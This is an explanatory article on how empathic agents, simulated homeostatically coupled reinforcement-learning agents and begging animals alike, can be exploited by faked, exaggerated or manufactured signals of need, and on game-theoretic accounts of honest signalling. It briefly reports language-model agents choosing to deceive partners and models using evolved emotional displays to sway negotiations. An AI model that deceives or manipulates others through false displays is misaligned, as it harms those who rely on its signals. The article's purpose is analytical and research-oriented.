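# Exploiting empathic agents through faked or exaggerated signals of need

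## How one agent's need can enter another agent's reward

An empathic agent, in the broad sense, is one whose motivation depends on the condition of another. Examples include parents that feed crying young and some simulated agents that researchers have trained to share food with a hungry partner. These agents seldom know the other's condition directly. They rely on a display, such as a cry, an open beak, a facial expression, a written message or a reported number. Whoever controls the display therefore has some control over the help, and can get more of it than the underlying need warrants by displaying a need that does not exist (faked need) or overstating a real one (exaggerated need). Biologists know the problem from begging nestlings and from cuckoos, whose chicks are raised by foster parents of another species. The problem is newer in artificial agents, and most of the experiments with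 them concern the earlier step of how an agent can come to help at all.

### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Homeostasis is the process by which living things keep internal conditions, such as body temperature or blood glucose, within the range they need to survive. The state is the internal condition being regulated, such as an energy level, and the set point is its target value. The drive is a number that is zero at the set point and grows with the state's distance from it.

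Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually the designer decides what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the agent's body instead, as the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive. With a scaling constant β, the reward for one step is

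r = β(D_now − D_next)

where D is the drive. Suppose that the drive is the squared distance from a set point of 0, that β is 100, and that a meal raises the energy level by 0.1. For an agent at −0.5, the meal lowers the drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns a reward of 9. For an agent at −0.1 the same meal earns 1. For an agent already at the set point it earns −1, because the meal pushes the state past its target. So the worth of food depends on how depleted the eater is, with no separate rule to make it so.

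Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, under this definition, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the state closest to the set point over time. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future, counting a reward for less the later it comes. Without discounting, the total reward along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends, so an agent could stray dangerously far from its set point and return without losing any reward overall. With discounting, an agent that learns well will keep whatever quantity is inside D low, and the mathematics does not require that quantity to concern only the agent's own body.

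### The Possessor and the Partner

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, put a second body into the drive. They took their set-up from Frans de Waal's experiments with brown capuchin monkeys, in which two monkeys sat on either side of a mesh, only one could reach food, and that one would often let the other have some. In the simulation the agent with access to food is the Possessor and the agent without it is the Partner. The Possessor's drive is

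D = D_possessor + w·D_partner

where w, the coupling weight, sets how much the Partner's drive counts. At w = 0 the Partner's hunger is a matter of indifference to the Possessor, and at w = 1 it counts as much as the Possessor's own. Yoshida and Man used w = 0.5 throughout.

In the smallest version of the game, each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. The Possessor can EAT, which restores its own energy, or PASS, which restores the Partner's. The Partner has no actions. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row. An uncoupled Possessor should always eat, because its own energy may drop to Low whenever it passes.

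Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95 for High and −ln 0.05 for Low, so falling from High to Low raises it by about 2.94. With coupling, a High Possessor that passes food to a Low Partner has an expected loss of 0.29 on its own account (a tenth of 2.94) and gains 1.47 through the Partner (half of 2.94). Looking one step ahead, passing is much the better choice.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor to separate knowing about the Partner's need from being moved by it. Psychologists call the ability to infer another's state cognitive empathy. They call it affective empathy when another's state directly affects one's own.

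| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's state | Partner's drive counts in the Possessor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Cognitive | yes | no |
| Affective | no | yes |
| Full | yes | yes |

The Possessor learned to help only in the affective and full conditions, where the Partner's drive affected its reward. In the other two it rarely passed food, and the episodes stayed short. The affective Possessor could not see how its Partner was doing, and it passed food so often that the Partner had more than it needed. The full Possessor could see the Partner's state and passed food mostly when the Partner was Low.

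The pattern held in two larger worlds. One is a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner confined to the left end, so the Possessor must fetch food and carry it across to help. Energy is a continuous number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with a meal. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the episode ends when either agent leaves the range from −1 to 1. The worked example above uses these values and extends to the coupled case. A meal for a Partner at −0.5 is worth 4.5 to the Possessor, half of what the Partner itself would gain. If the Possessor is also at −0.5, eating is worth 9 and it should eat. If it is at −0.1, eating is worth 1 and it should pass the food. A Possessor at −0.3 gains equally from eating and from feeding a Partner at −0.55. These figures are calculated from the published equations for a single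 meal and leave out the walk and everything that comes after, but they give a fair idea of what w = 0.5 means. The Possessor puts itself first when both are equally hungry, and gives way when the Partner is roughly twice as badly off.

In the other world, both agents move freely over a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can no longer move, and accidents occasionally leave a healthy agent in this state. Yoshida and Man show one coupled agent collecting food and bringing it to an immobile partner, which then recovers enough energy to move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to do this.

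The failure of the cognitive condition is less surprising than the word "empathy" suggests. That Possessor receives a number describing the Partner, but its reward does not depend on the number, so it has no reason to learn to act on it. The Partner's collapse does end the episode for both agents, which could give the Possessor a reason to help, but this incentive was evidently too weak. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed even that incentive in a separate replication, which used a small hand-built controller that plans ahead and does not learn. Without coupling, access to the partner's state again changed nothing. Sanyal acknowledges that in this design a coupling weight of zero cuts the only path from the partner's state to the agent's choices, so the result cannot show that observation never supports helping in richer systems.

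Sanyal's positive results are more informative because they show that helping depends on both the task conditions and the signal. In a one-step food-sharing task, the agent switched from eating to passing only at a coupling weight of about 0.91. In a longer corridor task, 0.25 was enough when energy costs were low, but at medium and high costs the agent failed to rescue its partner in time at any weight up to 1. No single coupling weight therefore makes an agent helpful across tasks. Sanyal also fed the coupling channel an incorrect reading of the partner's energy without changing the rest of the controller, and the agent stopped helping even though the partner's need was unchanged. A coupled agent responds to the reading it receives, whether or not that reading is accurate.

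In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) had agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that predicting a partner's moves did not produce cooperation unless the agents also gave weight to the partner's payoff. They also found that one-sided concern left the more empathic agent open to exploitation. The game has no displays of need, so this exploitation came through the partner's moves.

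Some researchers want robots to have affective coupling because they think it would make them safer. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and performing the appropriate response. They compare a machine with only these abilities to a sociopath, who can read another's pain without being restrained by it. They propose artificial agents that are vulnerable and fully empathic. Their co-author Antonio Damasio says in Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that the aim is for the machine to plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

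### Reading the Partner's expression

In all of Yoshida and Man's experiments described so far, the simulation gave the Partner's true state to whichever part of the Possessor used it. Animals can't observe each other's internal states directly, and the 2024 paper ends by suggesting that agents might infer each other's states from emotional behaviour. Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents that do this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

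Each agent now has an encoder, a small neural network that turns its internal state, a single number, into an expression of five numbers. The other agent can see the expression but not the state. Yoshida and Man set the encoder's weights at random, froze them, and gave both agents the same copy. Because the weights are random, no pattern of five numbers is predefined as a grimace or a smile.

The Possessor learns what an expression means from its own case, where it has access to both state and expression. It trains a second network, the decoder, to recover its state from its expression. Training reduces the average squared error between the decoder's estimate and the Possessor's actual state, and needs no information about the Partner. The Possessor then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy. The square of that estimate is the Partner's estimated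 drive, which replaces the true drive in the coupling equation, again with w = 0.5.

Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times, with a trained decoder and with one left at its random starting values. In the cognitive and full conditions, they had the Possessor observe either the Partner's raw expression (type A) or the decoded estimate (type B). The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the five-position world, with 95% confidence intervals. The affective Possessor observes neither, so it has one figure for each decoder.

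| | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder, type A | 356 ± 29 | 2147 ± 558 | 2625 ± 499 |
| Trained decoder, type B | 342 ± 36 | | 2812 ± 368 |
| Untrained decoder, type A | 368 ± 31 | 1628 ± 795 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Untrained decoder, type B | 295 ± 26 | | 1182 ± 791 |

The cognitive figures are about what one would expect if the Partner received no food. An unfed agent that starts at the set point and loses 0.003 a step reaches −1 after 333 steps. The full Possessor with a trained decoder kept its Partner alive about eight times that long, using only the Partner's expressions. In this world, the Possessor could help without reading the Partner's state directly, at least while the expressions were honest.

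How much the decoder's training helped is less clear. In the full condition the gain is large, from 1182 steps to 2812 for type B, and the intervals are far apart. In the affective condition the intervals overlap, and the difference between 1628 and 2147 steps could be due to chance.

Yoshida and Man were surprised that the untrained decoder worked at all. They saw nothing similar in the two-state game and suggest that the continuous energy scale may be responsible, but they leave the explanation to further experiments. One plausible explanation is that a random decoder still turns the Partner's expression into a number that changes when the Partner eats. If the number happens to change in the right direction, the Possessor would earn reward for feeding the Partner and could learn to help without an accurate estimate of the Partner's hunger.

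That possibility comes from a change between the two papers. When the simulation supplied the true state, the only way to lower the Partner's term in the equation was to improve the Partner's condition. With the decoder, the term depends on the Partner's expression, and it tracks the Partner's condition only because of how Yoshida and Man built the encoder. They made the encoder identical in both agents, reasoning that animals of one species produce spontaneous expressions by similar mechanisms. A decoder trained on the Possessor's own body therefore also works for the Partner's; with a different encoder, even an honest Partner could be misread. They also made the encoder fixed, so that a given state always produces the same expression. The Partner has no action that alters its expression, so it cannot look hungrier than it is, and in the two worlds where Yoshida and Man tested the decoder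 it has no actions at all. This design makes it safe for the Possessor to trust what it sees, and the experiments did not test how the same Possessor would treat a Partner that could choose its expression.

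## Four ways to obtain more help than is needed

A Partner that could choose its expression could get more food by looking hungrier than it is, but lying is not the only way. The Possessor acts on a drive, and the Partner's contribution to that drive depends on the Partner's actual state, the display that conveys this state to the Possessor, and the set point the Possessor compares it with. Anyone who can change one of these can increase the drive, and therefore the help. A false display can either invent a need or exaggerate a real one, so there are four cases in total.

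### The four cases

A Partner whose energy is at its set point could fake need by showing the expression for an energy of −0.8. In Yoshida and Man's 2025 design, both agents have the same encoder, so a Partner that controlled the encoder's input would only have to enter −0.8 instead of its real energy. A healthy child who complains of a stomach ache to stay home from school is also faking need.

A Partner that exaggerates its need is at −0.1 but shows −0.8. For example, a householder with a burst pipe claims for the ruined carpet and also for a television that the water never reached. A receiver that checks only whether there is any need will catch faked need but not exaggerated need.

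Manufactured need is wholly real, but the signaller has caused it, or failed to prevent it, in order to get help. The rules of Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field would allow this, though they do not report it happening. An agent there loses 0.001 of energy at each step, so it could stop foraging at the set point, come to a halt at −0.7 after 700 steps, and wait for a delivery during the 300 steps left before the episode ends at −1. Everything it displayed as its energy fell would be true. Accidents in the field cause the same collapse suddenly, without the agent intending it. A helper with a record of its partner's energy could tell a sudden fall from a slow one (though a slow one might only mean bad luck in finding food), but the drive equation uses only the current level. An everyday example is an adult son who spends his rent money on a holiday, counting on his parents, and then truthfully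 tells them that he cannot pay the rent.

A signaller that shifts its set point reports its state truthfully but raises the standard for "enough". A tenant whose landlord pays for the heating correctly reports that the room is at 21 degrees, but complains of the cold because he now regards 24 as the minimum. A Partner at −0.1 would announce that its set point had moved from 0 to 0.7, which turns a shortfall of 0.1 into one of 0.8. Whether this works depends on whose set point the receiver uses. Yoshida and Man fixed the Partner's set point at 0 in the Possessor's equation, so their Partner could not have raised it. A machine that looked after people with differing needs would often have to ask each person for the figure, because no one else would know it. Set points also move for good reasons, as when a nursing mother needs more food than she did a year earlier.

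Only faked and exaggerated need involve a false display, so an accurate meter on the Partner's energy would expose both. The meter would confirm a manufactured need, and with a shifted set point, its reading would match what the Partner had already reported.

### Honest error, and displays that are not signals

Help can also go astray when nobody is exploiting anybody. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that never observe one another's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to the others, which amounts to asking what it would have earned in their place. The agents exchange no messages, so there is no display to fake. They can still misjudge. Where two agents value different things, the estimate describes the observer's values and not the other's. An agent that spends all its time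 cleaning a river may stop meeting apples and lose track of what an apple is worth, a problem that Mohamed and colleagues counter by replaying the agent's past rewards. And in one of their three games a single large penalty dominated the reward model, which made its estimates the weakest of the three. (Doing without messages would not rule out manufactured need. An agent that really did badly would still look badly off.)

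People make similar mistakes. Steven Byrnes (2025) notes in *Social drives 1* that someone who assumes others are like himself may want for them what he would like, regardless of what they would like. He also gives the example of concern for the suffering of teddy bears, where there is no signaller.

In other cases the receiver reads a display as a plea when it has some other function. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) is a study of simulated agents that evolved to escape from threats, including 112 with perfect scores drawn from more than 2,000 evolutionary runs. Some of these 112 called from safe cover to guide a partner, some called to mark the presence of a threat, and others had to hear their own call to keep escaping. A bystander who brought help in answer to this last kind of call, or to a weightlifter's grunt, would have wasted the effort, but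 neither the agent nor the weightlifter would have misled anyone.

A signal differs from these cases in that the response it brings has shaped it, through choice, learning or evolution. One kind of evidence for this is that the display depends on an audience and stops once it has worked. *Begging with a Purpose?* (2026) tested for both in free-ranging Hanuman langurs at six sites. The monkeys begged in 77 to 100 percent of experimental trials and never in control trials. They turned nose and body towards the experimenter in 80 to 100 percent of experimental trials, and at every site they stopped begging once they had food. This is good evidence that the begging is aimed at people, but it doesn't show whether the langurs were hungry.

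With language models, researchers can also read what the agent writes before it acts. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used agents' private reflections to separate deliberate lies from hallucinations, which are false statements made without any plan to mislead. With no evolutionary pressure towards either honesty or deception, agents built on the model Gemini chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns, and those built on Qwen in 60 percent. The method depends on the reflections being accurate, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour. A display can exploit an empathic agent without any intention to deceive, as long as it overstates the need and persists because it brings help.

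### A worked example

The figures below are calculated from Yoshida and Man's equations for the five-position world, not measured in an experiment. An agent's deficit is how far its energy is below its set point. As before, the drive is the square of the deficit, a meal restores 0.1, and w is 0.5. The calculations omit the walk between food and Partner, and also the constant β, which would multiply every figure by 100.

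A Possessor with a deficit of 0.3 would lower its drive from 0.09 to 0.04 by eating a meal, a gain of 0.05. Its Partner has a deficit of 0.1 and shows it honestly. The meal would lower the Partner's drive from 0.01 to 0, and half of that drop counts for the Possessor, a gain of 0.005, so the Possessor eats the meal itself. If the Partner instead shows a deficit of 0.8, the Possessor expects the meal to lower the displayed drive from 0.64 to 0.49. Half of that drop is 0.075, which is more than the 0.05 it would gain by eating, so it gives the food away.

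The choice switches at a deficit of 0.55, as it did with honest Partners, but the figure that counts is the displayed one. For a Possessor with deficit h, the switch comes at

0.05 + (h − 0.05)/w

so the more the Possessor cares, the smaller the lie that will do. At w = 1 a display of 0.3 is enough. At w = 0.25 the Partner would have to show 1.05, which lies outside the range in which it could be alive, and no believable display would get it the meal.

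All four kinds of excess look alike to this Possessor, as the table shows.

| Case | Partner's real energy | Set point | Displayed energy | Possessor's expected gain from feeding | Effect of the meal on the Partner's own drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.005 | falls by 0.01 |
| Faked need | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.075 | rises by 0.01 |
| Exaggerated need | −0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.075 | falls by 0.01 |
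| Manufactured need | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.075 | falls by 0.15 |
| Shifted set point | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.075 | falls by 0.15 (by 0.01 on the old set point) |

The last column shows that exploiters gain less than one might expect. The faker ends up worse off because the meal pushes it past the set point. In this world, food benefits a Partner only when its real deficit is above 0.05, so outright faking helps the signaller only if it can store, sell or divert what it gets, as it can with money but mostly can't with soup. The exaggerator gains 0.01, while the Possessor loses 0.05. The agent that manufactures its need gains 0.15 from the meal, but only after letting its drive climb from 0.01 to 0.64. That could be worthwhile if idleness saved it something, but it would save little in the two-dimensional field, where an agent loses the same energy whether it moves or not.

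The Partner gains by exaggerating its need because the Possessor is hungry too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that honesty is always a person's best move in an "assistance game", where the person sends a message about their preferences to a machine whose only aim is to maximise that person's payoff. The same is true in the grid world if the Possessor has no drive of its own. It would feed the Partner whenever the displayed deficit exceeded 0.05, which is exactly when food benefits the Partner, so the Partner could not gain by lying. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people who may want different things, which can give each of them a reason to mislead the machine. In the version it analyses, people show their preferences by making choices before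 the machine does, so misleading it means making a worse choice for oneself. The paper examines how far this loss reduces the incentive to mislead.

The incentive to exaggerate also shrinks if the Partner cares about the Possessor. Suppose the Partner counts half of the Possessor's drive as well as its own. Exaggerating then gains it 0.01 for itself but loses it 0.025 through its concern for the Possessor, so it does better to tell the truth. It would still gain by lying if its real deficit were between 0.175 and 0.55. If each agent counted the other's drive as fully as its own, that range would disappear, because the Partner would want the food only when its deficit exceeded 0.3, and the Possessor would then hand it over anyway.

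### Which lies pay

The worked example covers only the next meal and assumes that after the Partner eats, its display will fall by 0.1. A Possessor that learns from experience finds out how its reward actually changes after it gives, which depends on what the Partner displays next.

The Possessor discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which Yoshida and Man set at 0.99. Adding up the discounted drops in drive over a long run and collecting the terms gives

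D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The Possessor cannot change D₀, so it can earn more only by keeping the later drives low.

Suppose that the Partner always signals a deficit of 0.8, whether it gets food or not. The signal then adds 0.32 to the drive at every step. This changes the total by the same amount for every course of action (over an endless run the amount is zero), so it cannot make feeding the Partner look better than eating. The Possessor will learn to treat this Partner as it would treat one it cared nothing about. The Partner therefore also loses the help it would have received by signaling honestly when it really was hungry.

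The Possessor's incentive to help depends on the difference between what the Partner displays after help and what it would have displayed without it. If the display drops from 0.8 to 0.7 after a meal and returns to 0.8 after n steps, feeding is worth 0.075 × (1 − γⁿ) to the Possessor. That is less than 0.001 if the Partner resumes its cry after one step, about 0.007 after ten steps, and about 0.048 after a hundred. A lying Partner therefore does best to lower its display when help arrives and raise it again later, waiting long enough to make feeding worthwhile to the Possessor but not so long that it misses meals.

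The Partner's displayed deficit can also drop by more than a real meal would reduce it. If it went from 0.8 to 0 after one meal, the Possessor would gain 0.32. The most the Possessor could gain by eating that meal itself is 0.19, when it is at the edge of survival. The Possessor has plenty of evidence from its own body that a meal restores only 0.1, but its reward is calculated without comparing the Partner's display to that evidence.

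Adding a fixed amount to the real deficit also works, because the drive is the square of the deficit. A Partner that always shows 0.4 more than its real deficit still shows a fall of 0.1 when it eats, and that fall lowers the drive more from a large deficit than from a small one. If the drive were simply the deficit, the padding would gain the Partner nothing while it was really hungry. Even with the squared drive, padding has a drawback. The display reaches zero only when the Partner's energy is 0.4 above its set point, so a Possessor with food to spare would keep feeding it towards that level.

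An honest Partner's display also falls after a meal and rises again over about 33 steps as the Partner loses energy. The langurs also stopped begging after getting food. So the rise and fall are not evidence of lying, and an observer who knew only the pattern of the display could not tell a profitable liar from an agent with a larger appetite.

The argument against constantly signaling need holds only if the receiver learns while the liar is present. Sanyal's hand-built controller plans with a fixed model of what passing food does, so it would probably keep giving to a Partner that never looked any better. A Possessor that learned with honest Partners and then stopped learning would probably do the same, because it would still have the habit of feeding any Partner that looks hungry.

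### Which agents a false display can reach

Yoshida and Man's full Possessor both sees the Partner's display and has a stake in it, so it can learn to base each act of giving on what it sees. A Partner could manipulate it moment by moment, crying when the Possessor has food in hand and keeping quiet otherwise.

The affective Possessor has the same stake but does not see the display. It decides from its position, its own energy and whether it is carrying food. A false display can affect it only during learning, through the rewards it collects, by raising the average rate at which it gives. Once learning stops, displays have no effect on it. This is poor protection, because the same inability to see the display led Yoshida and Man's affective Possessor to overfeed an honest Partner.

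A display of need does not influence the cognitive Possessor, which sees everything but has no stake in the Partner's need. To change its behavior, a Partner would have to offer or threaten something that affected the Possessor's own energy.

### Sympathy as an incentive

Byrnes finds the same weakness through neuroscience. He thinks someone may one day build artificial general intelligence that learns the way brains do, and he wants it to care about people for their own sake. So in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces human compassion. The follow-up, *Social drives 1*, calls one of the circuit's outputs "Sympathy Reward", which is pleasure when a friend seems to feel pleasure and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. Byrnes says this reward tracks how the other person appears to be doing, which can differ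 from how they are, and that just believing a distant friend is suffering can trigger it.

Byrnes writes that if I care about your wellbeing, "you can manipulate me based on what emotions you feel". A good actor can do the same with projected emotions. Each of us therefore has an incentive to feel, or pretend to feel, whatever works on the people who care about us. Pretending covers faked and exaggerated need, while making oneself feel distress is closer to manufactured need because the distress is real. Byrnes gives the point only a few sentences, offers no experiment for it, and calls his account of the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified. But the argument about incentives requires only a reward that depends on another's apparent feelings, whatever the anatomy, so a brain-like machine with such a reward would have the same weakness.

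Byrnes also describes how people made miserable by another's suffering can avoid helping. They can look away, or decide that the sufferer is unimportant, an enemy, or really doing fine. Yoshida and Man's agents can't do this. This escape somewhat limits how hard a signaller can push a human receiver, but it can also leave people in real need without help.

### The missing experiment

A search of work published up to October 2026 found no experiment in which the partner of a homeostatically coupled agent chooses what it displays. The closest is Sanyal's test, in which the experimenter, not the partner, introduced a wrong reading. That error deprived a needy partner of help, whereas exploitation requires an error that gets the partner more help than it needs.

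In other studies, the agents do choose what to show. *EvoEmo* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find which emotions a language model should display at each turn while haggling over a price with another model. The evolved displays changed the outcomes significantly. In *EmoDistill* (2026), a policy learned from recorded negotiations between models picks the emotion for each stage of a dispute over a debt and the words to express it. The models that receive these displays have no energy level to maintain and no drive coupled to another agent's, so a display can sway them only through the conversation.

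Albarracin and colleagues found that an agent can be completely exploited through its partner's moves alone. When an agent that put a weight of 0.6 on its partner's payoff played one that put no weight on its partner's payoff, the first cooperated and the second defected, so the defector got 5 points a round and the cooperator got 0. Predicting the partner's moves better did not protect the cooperator, because its weight stayed fixed whatever it predicted.

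Testing false displays would require only a modest change to the grid world. The Partner would need an action that shifts the number entering its encoder and a reward for lowering its own real drive, and both agents would then learn together. If the arithmetic above is right, constant crying should disappear, and displays that drop after a meal should become more common. The Possessor would not learn to detect false displays, because its decoder trains only on its own body. The false display goes straight into its reward, so the better it learns, the more reliably it will do whatever makes the Partner look well.

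## Why a signal of need can stay honest

If a louder cry brings more food, a chick that exaggerates its hunger will get more than one that does not, and more of its offspring will survive to inherit the habit. After enough generations, every chick should cry as loudly as it can, hungry or not. Parents would then learn nothing from the crying and would do better to feed by some other rule. Once they stopped listening, crying would be wasted effort. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) describes the same collapse in communication generally, where frequent lying leads receivers to stop listening, which leaves senders no reason to signal.

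Yet chicks go on begging and parents go on responding. Biologists explain this with game theory, by looking for an honest equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which the signaller's display tracks its need, the receiver responds to the display, and neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The animals do not have to work this out, because natural selection favours whichever behaviour leaves more surviving relatives. The Partner in the worked example above could exaggerate without any drawback, but much of the theory of honest signalling deals with displays that have some drawback for the signaller.

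### Signals of need and signals of quality

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is believable because it is wasteful. Only an animal with strength to spare can waste some of it. According to *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010), theorists doubted the idea until Alan Grafen showed in a formal model that it could work. Grafen's 1990 model concerns signals of quality, such as courtship displays. All males gain about the same from a successful courtship, but a given display is a greater strain on a weak male than on a strong one, so weak males do better with a modest display.

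A begging chick advertises weakness, so its honesty needs another explanation. In *How costly is the honest signaling of need?*, Nöldeke and Samuelson (1999) define a signal of need as one that costs the same whatever the sender's condition, while the benefit of a response depends on that condition. For example, queuing for an hour in the cold outside a soup kitchen is about equally unpleasant for everyone, but only hungry people think the soup is worth the wait.

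The distinction is an idealisation. A starving chick may find it harder to shout than a well-fed one, so both the cost and the benefit of shouting would depend on its condition. Hurd reports that Tom Getty objected to Grafen's model on similar grounds, pointing out that a strong male may also gain more from a successful courtship.

Some signals stay honest without burdening the signaller, because the signaller cannot fake them. Biologists call such a signal an index. Hurd's example is the croak of a toad, which is deeper in a larger animal because of the physics of sound. The expressions of Yoshida and Man's agents were also indices, since the Partner could not alter them. A chick's cry is not an index, because the chick can cry when it is full.

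### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith modeled the problem as a simple game in 1991. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the English statesman who lay wounded after the battle of Zutphen and gave his water to a comrade he thought needed it more.

The simplified version below has two levels of need, one signal with a fixed cost, and a donor whose own condition is known. It subtracts the signal's cost from the signaller's chance of survival, as Bergstrom and Lachmann do in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997). They note that the results are similar when the cost multiplies the chance of survival instead.

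A donor holds one indivisible resource that guarantees the survival of whoever consumes it. Giving it away lowers the donor's chance of survival by d = 0.2. Going without it lowers a needy signaller's chance of survival by a = 0.8 and a healthy one's by b = 0.3. The donor and signaller have a relatedness of r = 0.5, so each gives the other's loss half the weight of its own (r corresponds to the coupling weight w in the artificial agents). The donor cannot see whether the signaller is needy or healthy.

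| | Needy signaller | Healthy signaller |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller's loss without help | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Half of that loss, which is what helping is worth to the donor | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Donor's net gain from helping, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Signaller's net gain from help, after counting half of the donor's 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The donor should help a needy signaller, because 0.4 is more than 0.2, and refuse a healthy one, because 0.15 is less than 0.2. A healthy signaller also wants help, so it has a reason to lie.

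Now suppose that asking has a cost c, whether or not the donor responds. Getting help is worth that cost to a needy signaller if c is below 0.7, but to a healthy one only if c is below 0.2. At any cost between those figures, needy signallers ask, healthy ones stay silent, and the donor does best to help those who ask. When c is exactly 0.2, a healthy signaller neither gains nor loses by lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann treat this cost, b − rd, as the lowest at which a signal is believable.

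The healthy signaller refrains from lying partly because it has a stake in the donor's survival. A signaller with no such stake, such as a cuckoo chick, would gain the full 0.3 by lying, so only a cost above 0.3 would deter it. A signal costing 0.25 would deter the donor's relatives from lying, but not the cuckoo chick.

### When need varies by degree

In Godfray's model, also from 1991, a parent decides how much food to give a chick whose need can take any value in a range. Food the parent holds back helps it raise later young. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) gives the equations with Godfray's constants. A chick in condition q that receives an amount z of food gains 1 − e^(−qz), and each unit of food given reduces the parent's gain from later young by 0.08. A chick with a low q needs more food to gain as much.

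Suppose a hungry chick has q = 1 and a well-fed chick has q = 2, and no chick is less needy than the well-fed one. According to the equations, a parent that knew their conditions would give the hungry chick 1.83 units and the well-fed chick 1.26. The chicks would want more, 3.22 and 1.96, because each counts its own gain in full, while the parent counts it at half.

The parent stops giving when another crumb would add twice as much to the chick's fitness as it would take from the parent's. The chick would still benefit from that crumb, because it gains two units of fitness for each unit the parent loses. It subtracts half of the parent's loss, which falls on its future siblings, and is left with a net gain of 1.5. The chick will therefore stop asking for more only if the extra begging lowers its own fitness by 1.5 units for each unit the parent loses.

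Nöldeke and Samuelson proved the general result. The cost of an honest signal equals the parent's loss from the extra food, multiplied by

1/r₁ − r₂

where r₁ is the parent's relatedness to the chick and r₂ is the chick's relatedness to its future siblings. With full siblings this is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With half-siblings it is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so begging has to cost more where a chick has less reason to care about the parent's later young. In the example, feeding the hungry chick costs the parent 0.046 more than feeding the well-fed one, and an honest cry costs the hungry chick 0.068.

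The logic of the Sidney game still applies. A well-fed chick would gain about 0.03 by passing as hungry, after allowing for the harm to its siblings, while a hungry chick gains 0.10 by being believed. If these were the only two possible conditions, any signal cost between those figures would keep the chicks honest. But chicks can also be in any condition in between, so each small exaggeration must be unprofitable too, and only a cost of 0.068 achieves that.

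### Only the lie has to be expensive

In both models, the well-fed chick stays honest because of what it would lose by lying. The hungry chick also loses something by crying, and many biologists concluded that honest signals require such a loss. But if the hungry chick could make the same cry without losing anything, the well-fed chick would have no more reason to lie than before. The emergency alarm on a train works this way, since pulling it is free in an emergency and brings a fine otherwise.

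Hurd makes the same point about animals. The cost that prevents exaggeration may look just like a handicap even though no honest signaller incurs it. One of his examples is the threat display of a newly moulted arthropod whose large claw is still useless. Waving the claw has little cost in itself, but the claw is easily damaged if the opponent attacks. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Lachmann, Szamado and Bergstrom constructed honest equilibria with cost-free signals for both Grafen's and Godfray's games.

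Számadó, Czégel and Zachar analysed Godfray's model without Nöldeke and Samuelson's assumption that a cry reduces every chick's fitness by the same amount. They found that signals also stay honest when the reduction is proportional to the chick's own gain from the extra food, and under infinitely many mixtures of the two rules. The table applies three rules to the same two chicks, with figures calculated from the published equations.

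| How the cost works | Cost to the hungry chick of its honest cry | Cost to the well-fed chick of the same cry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the parent's loss | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 0.75 times the chick's own gain | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| Five times the first rule minus four times the second | −0.027 | 0.179 |

A negative cost means that the chick would benefit from crying even if no food came. In every row, the well-fed chick's cost would be more than the 0.03 it could gain by lying, and the hungry chick's cost is less than the 0.10 it gains by telling the truth. In the second row, the well-fed chick's cost is lower than the hungry chick's, but lying would still leave it worse off.

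Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalised the result. Let B be the signaller's benefit from receiving an amount z, and let ẑ be the amount that the receiver would choose to give if it knew the signaller's condition. The signaller's fitness is B + T, where T is the effect of the signal itself:

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

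D is the fitness an honest signaller loses (if negative) or gains (if positive) by signalling. The next term cancels the signaller's incentive to ask for a little more than ẑ. The term after that, with ε above zero, makes the signaller's fitness peak at ẑ, so asking for slightly more or less lowers it. Honesty depends on those two terms, and D can take any value. Where the effect of signalling multiplies fitness, as in Grafen's model, the terms are not independent, but honest signals that leave the signaller's fitness unchanged or raise it are still possible.

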